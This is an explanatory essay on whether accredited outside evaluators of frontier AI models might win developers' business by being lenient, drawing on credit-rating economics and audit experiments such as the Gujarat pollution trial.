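# Would accredited evaluators of frontier AI models compete by being lenient?

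## Who tests frontier AI models, and what competing on leniency would mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train. The developer tests the model for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for behaviour such as deceiving users. Because the developer has a financial stake in the results, outside organisations test some models too. They include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, private firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Legislators in the United States have begun to write rules for registering, designating or licensing private evaluators. In other industries, certifiers whose clients choose and pay them have sometimes won business by being lenient,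 and the worry is that AI evaluators will do the same.

### How an outside evaluation works

Developers mostly use outside evaluations to support their own decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which staff first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, then whether the safeguards around it are good enough. Outsiders can help at either stage by rerunning or reviewing the developer's tests, trying different methods, or supplying knowledge that the company lacks.

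An evaluation begins with a contract that sets what the evaluator may test, how much access it gets and what it may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts privately and case by case. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning that they could send prompts to the model and read its answers, as a customer can, but could not see its internal workings. A few developers had also shared some internal documents, examples of the model's intermediate reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

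The evaluator then has to design a test for the specific risk. A quiz about pathogens is not enough to test for biological weapons risk, because a high score may reflect ordinary microbiology. Sometimes the developer has already written the test and the evaluator checks it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a "bottleneck assessment", in which the evaluator checks whether the developer's questions about laboratory work measure the abilities that experts consider necessary for developing such weapons. Some tests run automatically. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes these as repeatable methods that score each answer without direct human judgement, often with a second language model as the marker. In other tests, known as red-teaming, people try to write prompts that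 get past the model's safeguards.

Either way, the evaluator must also get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. This involves writing better instructions, giving the model tools and allowing it several attempts. The evaluator then compares the results with a threshold and writes a finding. It may publish the finding in its own report, or the developer may include it in the system card, the document that developers publish about a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators often had only days for all this and rarely more than a few weeks.

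People other than the developer also read the finding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI, and names businesses and governments among those who need them. A developer that hires biologists to learn what its model can do wastes its money on an easy test, but an easy test may be worth paying for if the developer wants something to show a customer or a regulator.

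### Certification, accreditation and licensing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification on its *Conformity assessment* page as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or service meets specific requirements. The organic label on a carton of milk is a familiar example.

Accreditation is a check on the organisation that does the testing. A hospital laboratory that analyses blood, for example, may be accredited by a national body that has examined its staff and procedures. The standard definition, quoted in Quality Magazine, centres on a body's "formal demonstration of its competence to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". Proposals for AI evaluators generally also require independence from the developer.

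Licensing goes further than accreditation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) defines it as a requirement to obtain and keep authorisation before providing goods or services, with penalties for those who operate without it. In many fields a laboratory can test without accreditation, but a taxi driver needs a licence to carry passengers for money.

None of these definitions specifies how thorough an assessor must be. Accreditation attests that a laboratory can do a test well, not that it will try its hardest for the public when its client would rather it didn't. Licensing evaluators is also different from requiring developers to hire one. The requirement creates customers who must buy a finding whether or not they want to learn from it, while a licence only limits who may sell it to them.

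### Capture and leniency competition

Leniency here means a finding more favourable to the developer than the evidence supports. It can result from capture, when one evaluator gives in to one client, or from leniency competition, when evaluators gain or keep clients because developers expect them to be more lenient than their rivals. People often conflate the two as a "race to the bottom".

An evaluator can be lenient to please a client even when it has no competitors. Suppose that a developer called Northfield has used the same evaluator, Hale, for three years, and that no other organisation can do the work. Hale's staff know that early access to the next model depends on Northfield's goodwill, so when a biology test result comes out close to the threshold for danger, they write that the model "raises no significant concern".

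Now suppose instead that there are two evaluators and no one can pressure either. Hale gives a model ten attempts at each task and counts a single success as proof that the model can do it. Orr thinks this is unrealistic and allows one attempt. Each applies its rule to every client. Northfield has tried both, notices that Orr tends to report fewer problems, and gives Orr its next contract. Two other developers do the same, and Hale lays off half its staff. If real attackers would try more than once, Orr's findings are too favourable, and most of the market now relies on them, although neither evaluator has changed its view of how to test. Hale may later cut its attempts to three to survive, which would make matters worse, but leniency was already winning business before then.

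Capture and competition on leniency need different remedies. Rules about shareholdings and job moves might have helped Hale resist pressure from Northfield, but they would do nothing about Orr, which is independent by any ordinary test. Giving all the work to one evaluator would end the competition but leave capture at least as likely as before. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on an evaluator to soften its conclusions for fear of losing access to future models. That is a danger of capture, and it would exist even if there were only one evaluator.

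An evaluator can also run weak tests to save money, even if no client cares how strict it is. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model of private AI regulators in which good tools and staff may cost more than a regulator can recover from its clients. Regulators in the model choose low quality unless they receive well-designed government payments.

### How a finding can be soft without a false statement

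A test can show that a model is able to complete a harmful task, but failing the test doesn't show that the model is unable to, because it may only have lacked the right prompt. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour an evaluator finds as a lower bound on what the model might do. An evaluator that searches less thoroughly will find less, and its report can still be accurate.

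Elicitation effort is the clearest example. A model will score lower if the evaluator gives it one attempt instead of ten, or leaves out tools that an attacker would give it. The right amount of effort is a matter of judgement even for evaluators with no client to please. UK AISI reports that when government evaluators met to compare practice, they asked which measures to prioritise, in elicitation and other areas, when money and time are limited.

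An evaluator can also be lenient by narrowing the scope of its tests. It can test single conversations and leave out long tasks that the model carries out on its own, or test the model and leave out the safeguards around it. A lenient report can still look thorough. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) warns of "tokenism", in which evaluators advertise their rigour with discoveries too minor to slow the developer down.

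Someone then has to decide what counts as dangerous. If the threshold is expert performance, a model that raises a beginner to the level of a graduate student passes. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing varied between organisations and were often unstated. The wording of results also leaves room for leniency. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" and "we could not rule out that the model can do this" may describe the same test, but a hurried reader will take the first as good news. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

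Timing can also soften a finding. The evaluator may test an early version of a model before the developer releases a stronger one, or the report may come out weeks too late to act on. An evaluator may also say nothing, either because the contract gives the developer a say over publication or because nobody pushed for the findings to be published.

Silence is the hardest of these to judge from outside, since evaluators have good reasons for some of it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends as much transparency as possible by default, but it also accepts that evaluators should hold back details of biological or cyber tests that could help an attacker or spoil the test for later use. UK AISI, summarising this advice, calls it "selective disclosure". A lenient evaluator and a careful one may therefore publish equally short reports. The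 other choices are ambiguous in the same way. Even a strict evaluator, given two weeks, has to leave something out, so a single report seldom shows whether the evaluator was lenient. Judging that requires comparing the report with another evaluator's result on the same model or with how the model later behaves.

### Early statements of the worry

The idea of a specialised outside evaluator for dangerous models is recent. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk on the plans of the team that later became METR, Barnes said it seemed good to make it "someone's job to look at models and decide if they're going to kill us". The problem then was that hardly anyone did this job.

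In 2020, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. They listed capture and collusion among the risks, and cited the credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. In a second paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they wrote that governments must be able to suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets" (the regulated companies).

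The LessWrong forum post *Would more model evals teams be good* considers a law requiring developers to get a certificate from a government-approved evaluator, and asks whether more lenient evaluators would then gain market share. One respondent suggested testing evaluators by mixing deliberately faulty models in with the real ones, but conceded that building such models was costly and that information about which ones were faulty would probably leak. Another had earlier estimated a chance of about 10% that less demanding standards would crowd out strict ones. In that scenario, though, the looser standards win because a consulting firm with a longer record proposes them, which isn't quite competition on leniency. The same respondent sensed that most people did not expect this to happen, perhaps because developers cared about catastrophic risk and because so few groups did this work. The small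 number of groups would become less of a reassurance as accreditation brought in new evaluators.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, also in 2023, gave the fullest early argument that evaluators would compete by being lenient. They considered a scheme in which an accredited organisation must evaluate each AI system before deployment, and argued that evaluators with lower standards would get more customers because they "are less demanding and provide the same perceived value". They expected evaluations to keep getting worse, because evaluators that discover few risks see little need to invest in better methods and so discover even fewer. They proposed an international consortium that would assign evaluators to models and limit the number of certificates.

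This was thin evidence. The two company episodes in that part of the paper, at Facebook and Google, concern pressure on a firm's own research and staff and involve no outside evaluator. There was also not much of a market to observe. The paper's list of third-party evaluators for September 2023, which was not presented as complete, has six names and identifies a developer as partner for only one of them. The paper offered a prediction, which is fairly exact because its reasoning rests on assumptions that one can check.

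### Five conditions for leniency competition

Spelled out, the prediction needs all of the following to hold to some degree.

1. The developer chooses its evaluator. If a regulator made the choice, or drew lots, an evaluator would win no clients by being easy.
2. A favourable finding is valuable to the developer. The forum post describes the opposite case, in which companies buy evaluations as they buy penetration tests (paid attempts to break into their own systems), because a failure after release would sink the share price. Evaluators would then compete to find the most faults.
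3. Evaluators differ in strictness. If a common method led them all to the same finding, there would be nothing to choose between.
4. The developer can predict which evaluator will be easier. Where results differ only by luck, a developer can still commission several assessments and show the best one, but no evaluator earns a following by being soft.
5. Those who rely on the finding cannot tell a lenient one from a strict one. If they could, they would discount it, and the developer would have gained little.

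The last two conditions are in some tension, since together they require developers to know something about evaluators that everyone else doesn't. Both could plausibly hold, because a developer sees the test plan and the access requests and remembers how the last engagement went, while an outsider may get one paragraph in a system card. Publishing methods and results in full would narrow that gap, but it would also show developers that had never hired an evaluator how strict it was.

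A legal mandate complicates the fifth condition. A bank can ignore findings from an evaluator it distrusts, but if a statute accepts certificates from any accredited evaluator, the regulator may have to accept one from an evaluator that the whole industry knows is lenient. In that case, being able to tell lenient evaluators from strict ones offers no protection unless someone also has the power to refuse the certificate or withdraw the accreditation.

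## Economic models of certifiers paid by the firms they judge

An evaluator that wins clients by being lenient may lose the public trust that made its findings worth buying. Since the 1990s, economists have built models of when this risk keeps certifiers honest. Many of these models concern credit rating agencies, because the issuer of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. These agencies, such as Moody's, grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The models' results apply to AI evaluators only where their assumptions fit.

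### Reputation as a discipline

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can lose its reputation only once. In each period, a new producer arrives with one item to sell. The item's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay that amount. Only the producer knows it beforehand, so buyers offer the average, 0.5, which is less than above-average items are worth.

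A certifier can inspect an item at a cost c and announce its true quality for a fee f. Producers whose items have quality above 2f pay the fee. The rest sell uncertified at a price of f, the average quality of items between 0 and 2f.

The certifier can also cheat, by giving a poor item the top grade in return for a bribe. The item then sells for 1 instead of f, so its producer would pay up to 1 − f. The bribe may come in an awkward form, such as a consulting contract, that is worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer. Strausz allows for this by multiplying the bribe by a number λ, which is at most 1. Buyers discover the item's real quality once they use it, and after one false grade they never trust the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest as long as the bribe is worth no more than the honest business it would lose:

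λ(1 − f) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2f)(f − c)

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a unit of income next period. The last two terms are the share of producers who buy certification and the profit on each.

A certifier that charges only what an inspection costs has no future profit to protect, so it will accept any bribe. Honest certification therefore needs a fee above cost. Strausz finds that impatient certifiers may have to charge more than a monopolist would choose in order to stay honest, because a higher fee leaves better items in the uncertified pool and so reduces what a producer gains by cheating. The effect is small. If inspection is free and bribes lose no value in transfer, the monopoly fee of 0.25 keeps a certifier honest when its discount factor δ is at least 0.857, and raising the fee to the ideal level of 0.29 lowers that threshold only to 0.854.

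Dividing the work between certifiers matters much more. With δ = 0.95, a fee of 0.1 and free inspection again, a single certifier would gain 0.9 from a bribe but lose future profits worth 1.52, so it stays honest. If two certifiers share the work equally, each has only 0.76 to lose and takes the bribe. Both would have to charge just over 0.12 to resist it. Strausz concludes that price competition ends in monopoly because one certifier serving the whole market can stay honest at a lower fee than two certifiers sharing it.

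The conclusion depends on buyers discovering the true quality every time and working out which fees are too low for a certifier to be trustworthy. Strausz acknowledges that if detection were imperfect, buyers could no longer be certain whether the certifier had been honest. An AI evaluator's lapses are harder to detect than a bad purchase, because a dangerous ability it missed may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

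The model also gives a reason to doubt a popular remedy for conflicts of interest, which is to separate auditing from consulting. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required US accounting firms to do this after the energy company Enron collapsed. Strausz argues that the separation could make auditors less honest, because they would have less future income to lose in a scandal. But clients could also use consulting contracts to reward lenient auditors, so the net effect on honesty could be positive or negative.

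*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines whether concern for reputation keeps a certifier strict. Rating agencies had made that argument after the 2008 financial crisis, telling critics that being lax would be too dangerous for them. In the model, a single agency earns trust by rating accurately, but that trust also makes inflated ratings easier to sell. Concern for reputation keeps the agency accurate only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, it may alternate between building trust with accurate ratings and using that trust to collect fees for inflated ones. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of present strictness than it seems, especially for an evaluator with only one line of business.

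### How much one client matters

A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, illustrates why the source of an evaluator's income matters so much. Suppose an evaluator has N clients who each pay the same amount, and it has reached an unwelcome result about one of them. If it reports the result strictly, it loses that client with probability q. If it is lenient, the truth comes out with probability p, in which case it loses all N clients. The expected loss is q clients for being strict and pN for being lenient, so being lenient is more profitable when q is greater than pN.

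Let q be 0.3. An evaluator with five clients and a 10% chance of exposure expects to lose 0.5 clients by being lenient and 0.3 by being strict, so it does better by being strict. If the chance of exposure falls to 5%, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.25 clients, and leniency becomes the better choice. With two clients, leniency is better at both levels, because the expected losses are 0.2 and 0.1. The break-even chance of exposure is 6% for five clients and 15% for two.

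Real clients are rarely equal, so the calculation should use the share of the evaluator's income that depends on the client in question. A developer that provides half the income has as much influence over the evaluator as one of two equal clients would, even if the evaluator also does small jobs for twenty others. Grants or government contracts reduce that influence, provided that the evaluator would lose them too if it were exposed as lenient.

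The value of p is more of a problem because it combines two events. Somebody has to discover the leniency, and the clients then have to leave. A developer has no reason of its own to drop an evaluator for being too lenient with another developer. It will leave only if customers, regulators or the public stop accepting that evaluator's findings.

A legal duty to accept them could bring p close to zero. In *Credit Rating Industry* (2013), a survey of research on rating agencies, Jeon and Lovo call this the "regulatory licence" view of ratings and attribute it to Partnoy. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated securities if the rating came from an agency it had recognised. On this view, issuers pay for a high rating because it reduces the regulatory costs of whoever buys their bonds, whether or not anyone believes the rating. The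 agency needs its official status more than a good reputation. Since every recognised agency sells much the same permission, the view predicts that they will compete by granting it easily.

Jeon and Lovo see some truth in both the regulatory licence view and the reputation view. The regulatory licence view more closely fits AI evaluators under a legal mandate, where accreditation could weaken the pressure on them to protect their reputations.

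### A second reputation, among the clients

In the models so far, clients care about an evaluator's reputation only because the public does. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel 2015) adds a reputation among the clients themselves. A rating agency wants investors to think it credible, but it also wants issuers to think it lenient, since they decide whether to hire it. Frenkel calls this a "double reputation". In a market with few issuers, the agency may inflate a rating partly to show them how it will treat them in future. Frenkel uses this to explain why rating inflation before the 2008 crisis appeared specifically in securities built from mortgages and other debts, which had few issuers. Where there are many issuers and each seldom returns, inflating one issuer's rating brings in little later business.

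Of these models, Frenkel's is closest to the leniency competition that Hale and Orr experienced, because in it issuers know which agencies are lenient and investors do not. An issuer usually knows the quality of its own product, so it can recognise a generous rating at once, while investors have to wait for a default.

Frontier developers have less of this advantage. They hire evaluators partly because they do not know everything their models can do, and a developer that receives a mild finding may not be able to tell whether the evaluator was lenient or the model was harmless. But the developer also sees how the evaluator works, so Northfield could notice that Orr was the easier choice without knowing whether Orr's findings were correct.

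Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, reach a similar result with a simpler argument. An agency is more willing to risk its reputation for an issuer that returns often or brings larger deals, because that issuer is worth more to it. The agency only has to compare the fees with the risk, so the result doesn't depend on anyone building a second reputation.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

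A developer can obtain a lenient finding even if every evaluator is strict, by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the mildest. This practice is called evaluation shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled the equivalent for credit ratings in 2009. In their model, each agency forecasts honestly and is right on average, but issuers choose which forecasts to publish. Published ratings are then too favourable if investors take them at face value.

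Suppose evaluators score how dangerous an AI model is, and the model's true score is 50. Each evaluator's score is right on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. If the developer gets two scores and publishes only the lower one, the published score will be 0.56s below the true score on average. The gap grows to 0.85s with three evaluators and 1.16s with five. If s is 10, the published score averages about 44 with two evaluators, 42 with three and 38 with five.

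If any score below 40 counts as a pass, a single evaluator would pass this model 16% of the time. A developer that can choose among three evaluators gets at least one pass 40% of the time, and with five, 58% of the time, even though no evaluator has done anything wrong.

The bias grows in proportion to s, which is central to Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation of ratings inflation. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why an upward bias appeared only much later. They attribute it to assets becoming more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them, but they may disagree widely about a complicated one. The example takes s as given, and only evidence can show how much AI evaluators' results differ.

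The example probably overstates the bias when evaluators use similar methods, because they will make some of the same mistakes. If shared errors account for three quarters of the variance, choosing the mildest result shifts the finding only half as far. But the shared errors remain, and they may be the greater danger if all the evaluators have overlooked the same ability.

Readers could also correct for shopping if they knew how many evaluations the developer had commissioned. If a published score was the lowest of three, for example, they could add 0.85s to it. The bias arises only when readers do not know the number of evaluations or do not think about it, and publishing every result would remove it.

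In this example no evaluator gains from the shopping, because each is equally likely to produce the mildest score. If the errors came instead from lasting habits, such as Orr's single attempt at each task, a developer that had shopped once would know whom to hire next time. It could then hire the most lenient evaluator without paying for the other evaluations, and shopping would become leniency competition.

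### What a second evaluator changes

Bolton and colleagues model dishonest ratings and shopping together, and compare a market with one rating agency to a market with two. An agency receives an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad. It then proposes a rating, which the issuer pays for only if the issuer chooses to publish it. In practice, as Jeon and Lovo describe, agencies have often received one fee for indicating the likely rating and another for delivering it. An issuer has no use for a bad rating, so an agency that proposes one earns nothing from publication.

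Some investors in the model understand these incentives, while others trust ratings completely. The trusting investors may be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments perform, or who must buy highly rated products under regulation. If an investment defaults after an agency has knowingly overrated it, investors ignore that agency from then on. An agency inflates a rating when the fee for a good rating exceeds the expected cost of getting caught. Inflation is more likely when many investors are trusting, which makes a good rating more valuable, and during booms, when defaults are rare.

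A second agency adds information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating, and trusting investors draw no conclusion from a missing rating. Bolton and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger. Two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one honest agency, and two inflating agencies do no better than one. The exception is that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, but this can occur only when few investors are trusting, and is most likely when the second rating adds little information.

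The paper also checks this result in a two-period version of the model, where an exposed agency loses the profit it would have earned later. In this version, whether agencies inflate depends on the same condition in both markets, so the exception disappears and a single agency always does better. Two periods are few for a theory of reputation, and the paper leaves a fuller model of long-run competition to later work.

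In this model, competition does harm because issuers shop for ratings, not because rival agencies make each other more lenient. One reason rivalry does not make them more lenient is that an issuer can buy both ratings, so the agencies do not have to compete for a single contract. A lone agency earns more from an inflated rating, because a favourable opinion is worth more when it is the only one, although it probably also has more to lose. If a law required each AI model to have one certificate, evaluators would be closer substitutes than these agencies are, and the pressure to be lenient would presumably be greater.

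In the model, the two problems call for different remedies. If issuers had to pay in advance, whatever the rating, agencies would no longer gain by inflating it. But issuers could still hide bad ratings unless they had to publish them all. Payment in advance would also remove the agency's incentive to spend money on accuracy, so someone would need to oversee its methods. For AI evaluators, paying in advance would not affect whom the developer hires next year, so the harm from Frenkel's second reputation would remain.

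Lizzeri reached a more hopeful conclusion about competition in a 1999 model. A monopoly certifier in the model does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and it keeps a large share of the gains. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumption, in models like Lizzeri's, that certifiers commit to a disclosure rule in advance, which rating agencies do not do. Competition among AI evaluators is therefore more likely to help if each must announce its tests, thresholds and publication rules beforehand and cannot change them for a client.

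Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, because this limits the bribes that clients are willing to offer. A cheating firm gains less from a plain "pass" that many products share than from a top score. But less detail would also make it harder for outsiders to notice narrow tests or soft wording.

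### How to pay for effort

Most of these models are about whether a certifier will report what it knows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han instead model private AI regulators that might test weakly to save money, and compare two ways a government could pay them for better work.

One way to pay regulators is to give them a bounty for each case of unsafe behaviour they catch. This fails if AI companies adjust their behaviour to the regulator they face. Companies under a vigilant regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nothing, earns no bounty and stops investing in better methods. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected, so that a good regulator is paid even when there is nothing to find.

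This second scheme depends on somebody later discovering what the regulator missed. Otherwise, a careless regulator collects the same payment as a careful one. Strausz's certifier also needs this later discovery to stay honest, but in that model buyers make it by using the product.

Having someone other than the developer pay the evaluator may not be enough to prevent leniency either. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model an online marketplace that publishes sellers' reputations and earns a commission on each sale rather than a fee for rating. It still has an incentive to inflate the ratings, because buyers buy more when they trust sellers more. An evaluator whose income grew with the number of AI models released would face a similar incentive, whoever paid it. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" system for credit ratings, in which a trading platform would pay the agency in place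 of the issuer. By the same reasoning, the platform might favor inflated ratings if it earned more when more securities were sold.

### Which way the models point

Four market features recur in this literature: few buyers, repeat buying, results that are hard to check, and more rivals. The table shows whether each one makes certifiers more or less lenient. Where a paper does not treat a feature directly, the entry is an inference from the paper's mechanism.

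| Model | Few buyers | Repeat buying | Hard-to-check results | More rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strausz | No change if the number of jobs stays the same | More honest | More lenient | More lenient, unless fees rise or one certifier takes the whole market |
| Mathis and colleagues | More lenient if they bring most of the income from complex products | More honest while the agency is building its name | More lenient | Not covered (one agency) |
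| Skreta and Veldkamp | No change | No change | More shopping | More shopping |
| Bolton and colleagues | More lenient if each buyer is larger | More lenient | More shopping, with an unclear effect on honesty | More shopping |
| Frenkel | More lenient | More lenient | More lenient if clients can still recognise leniency | More lenient if clients can switch |

The models differ most clearly on the effect of repeat business, which depends on why clients come back. In Strausz's model, the certifier gets future work because the public trusts it, which gives it a reason to be honest. In Frenkel's model, it also gets work because clients expect leniency, so the prospect of future income also encourages it to be lenient.

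Having few buyers looks harmless in Strausz's model because it assumes that a bribe can't exceed one producer's gain from one false grade. A certifier that accepts the bribe risks its income from all producers. But a frontier developer that buys a third of all evaluations could offer or withhold many future contracts at once, which would make the bribe much larger.

An outside certifier is also less necessary when there are few producers. Strausz considers m long-lived producers who take turns to sell, and finds that each can build a reputation of its own if δ is at least (2/3) raised to the power 1/m. That is 0.816 for two producers and 0.874 for three, while the outside certifier needs 0.854 if inspection is free and bribes lose no value. The certifier is therefore no more credible than the producers themselves when there are two, and has an advantage only when there are three or more.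 These exact numbers mean little outside the model, but the logic is relevant to an industry with a handful of leading developers.

In nearly every model, the problem is worse when results are hard to check, either because exposure is less likely or because honest evaluators disagree more. The effect is less clear in Bolton and colleagues' model, where more accurate methods make it easier to catch an agency that lied but also make its good ratings more valuable to trusting investors, and so more tempting to sell.

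Whether more competition among evaluators helps or does harm depends on rules that governments can at least partly set. Competition does harm where developers can hide unfavourable results, or where the law treats all accredited evaluators' certificates as equivalent. It is more likely to help where evaluators must follow the methods they have announced and developers must publish every evaluation they commission.

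## Experiments on who chooses and pays the assessor

The economic models assume that certifiers weigh their fees against the risk of exposure. Experiments can change who hires or pays real assessors, then check their reports against the truth to test whether they respond to such incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the most thorough test, a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

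### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

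These safeguards did not make the audits reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues point out that plants could shop for a favourable report, so an auditor had reason to build a reputation for leniency. But an auditor that skipped the measurements could also charge less, so we cannot tell from the prices whether plants wanted leniency or just a cheap audit. In a companion paper, the same economists found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in this market.

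The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A control group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
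- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported pollution within the legal limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checkers did. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. In the back-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The back-checkers also found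 more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring.

At the plants with assigned auditors, the gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at these plants still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 in the second year. Over the whole trial, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. They all held the same certification, so certification alone did not determine how strict they were.

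The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because almost all the improvement was at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest findings about AI models may likewise change little unless bad findings have consequences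 for the developer.

### Separating choice, payment and checking

Because the trial introduced the changes as a package, it cannot show how much each contributed, though two results offer clues. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. This comparison was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at control plants as well, apparently because they realised that someone might check there. Duflo and colleagues treat the back-check result as tentative.

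They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who face back-checks still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them. Having a regulator assign auditors at random doesn't prevent bribery if nobody checks the auditors' work. Higher pay without monitoring would probably achieve little, because auditors could take the money and go on as before.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits under the statewide scheme, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Duflo and colleagues had warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

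Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, though in much simpler settings than real markets. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) created experimental markets and varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could observe violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible in real audits. When they moved the power to hire and fire from managers to investors, the proportion of violations fell significantly. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations raised the total economic gains in the market.

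Auditors in this experiment still had a reason to please investors, but investors gain from accurate reports. Competition among assessors may therefore be harmless, or even useful, if the people who rely on the findings choose the assessor. It is harder to say who would make that choice for frontier AI, because many people at risk from a dangerous model never buy anything from its developer.

In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés ran an experiment that separated choosing an auditor from paying one. It imitated audits of suppliers' social responsibility, such as how they treat workers. Auditors saw imperfect evidence about a firm's practices and then reported them as good or bad. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither. Firms that could choose saw how often each auditor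 had given favourable reports in earlier rounds, and the auditor picked first earned more.

According to Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix, auditors in the first of two studies gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when the firm only paid them, and 64% when it did neither. The second study halved the financial advantage of being picked first, and the overall differences were no longer statistically significant. But when the evidence made bad practices more likely than not, auditors chosen by the firm still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, against about 20% in the other two versions.

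The firms' choices are the most direct experimental evidence of leniency competition. In the first study, auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time won the better-paid position in 65% of rounds, while stricter auditors won it in 34% to 42%. In a survey afterwards, 85% of the firms in this version agreed that they had preferred auditors with a reputation for favourable reports. The Gujarat trial did not test whether strict auditors lost clients.

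However, the experiment gave firms each auditor's record, which made leniency unusually easy to recognise. An AI developer would have to piece that record together. The participants were also about 20 years old on average and played for tokens. Those acting as auditors were given the evidence and did not have to gather it, so the experiment cannot show whether an evaluator would run weaker tests to please a client.

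Even so, many auditors resisted the incentive. The penalties for a wrong report were so small that an auditor who cared only about money would have given a favourable report whenever the firm could choose its auditor. The leniency came mainly from auditors who said they felt obliged to the firm. Those who gave in did not seem to have persuaded themselves that the firm was good, since their estimates of its practices were no more favourable than other auditors'.

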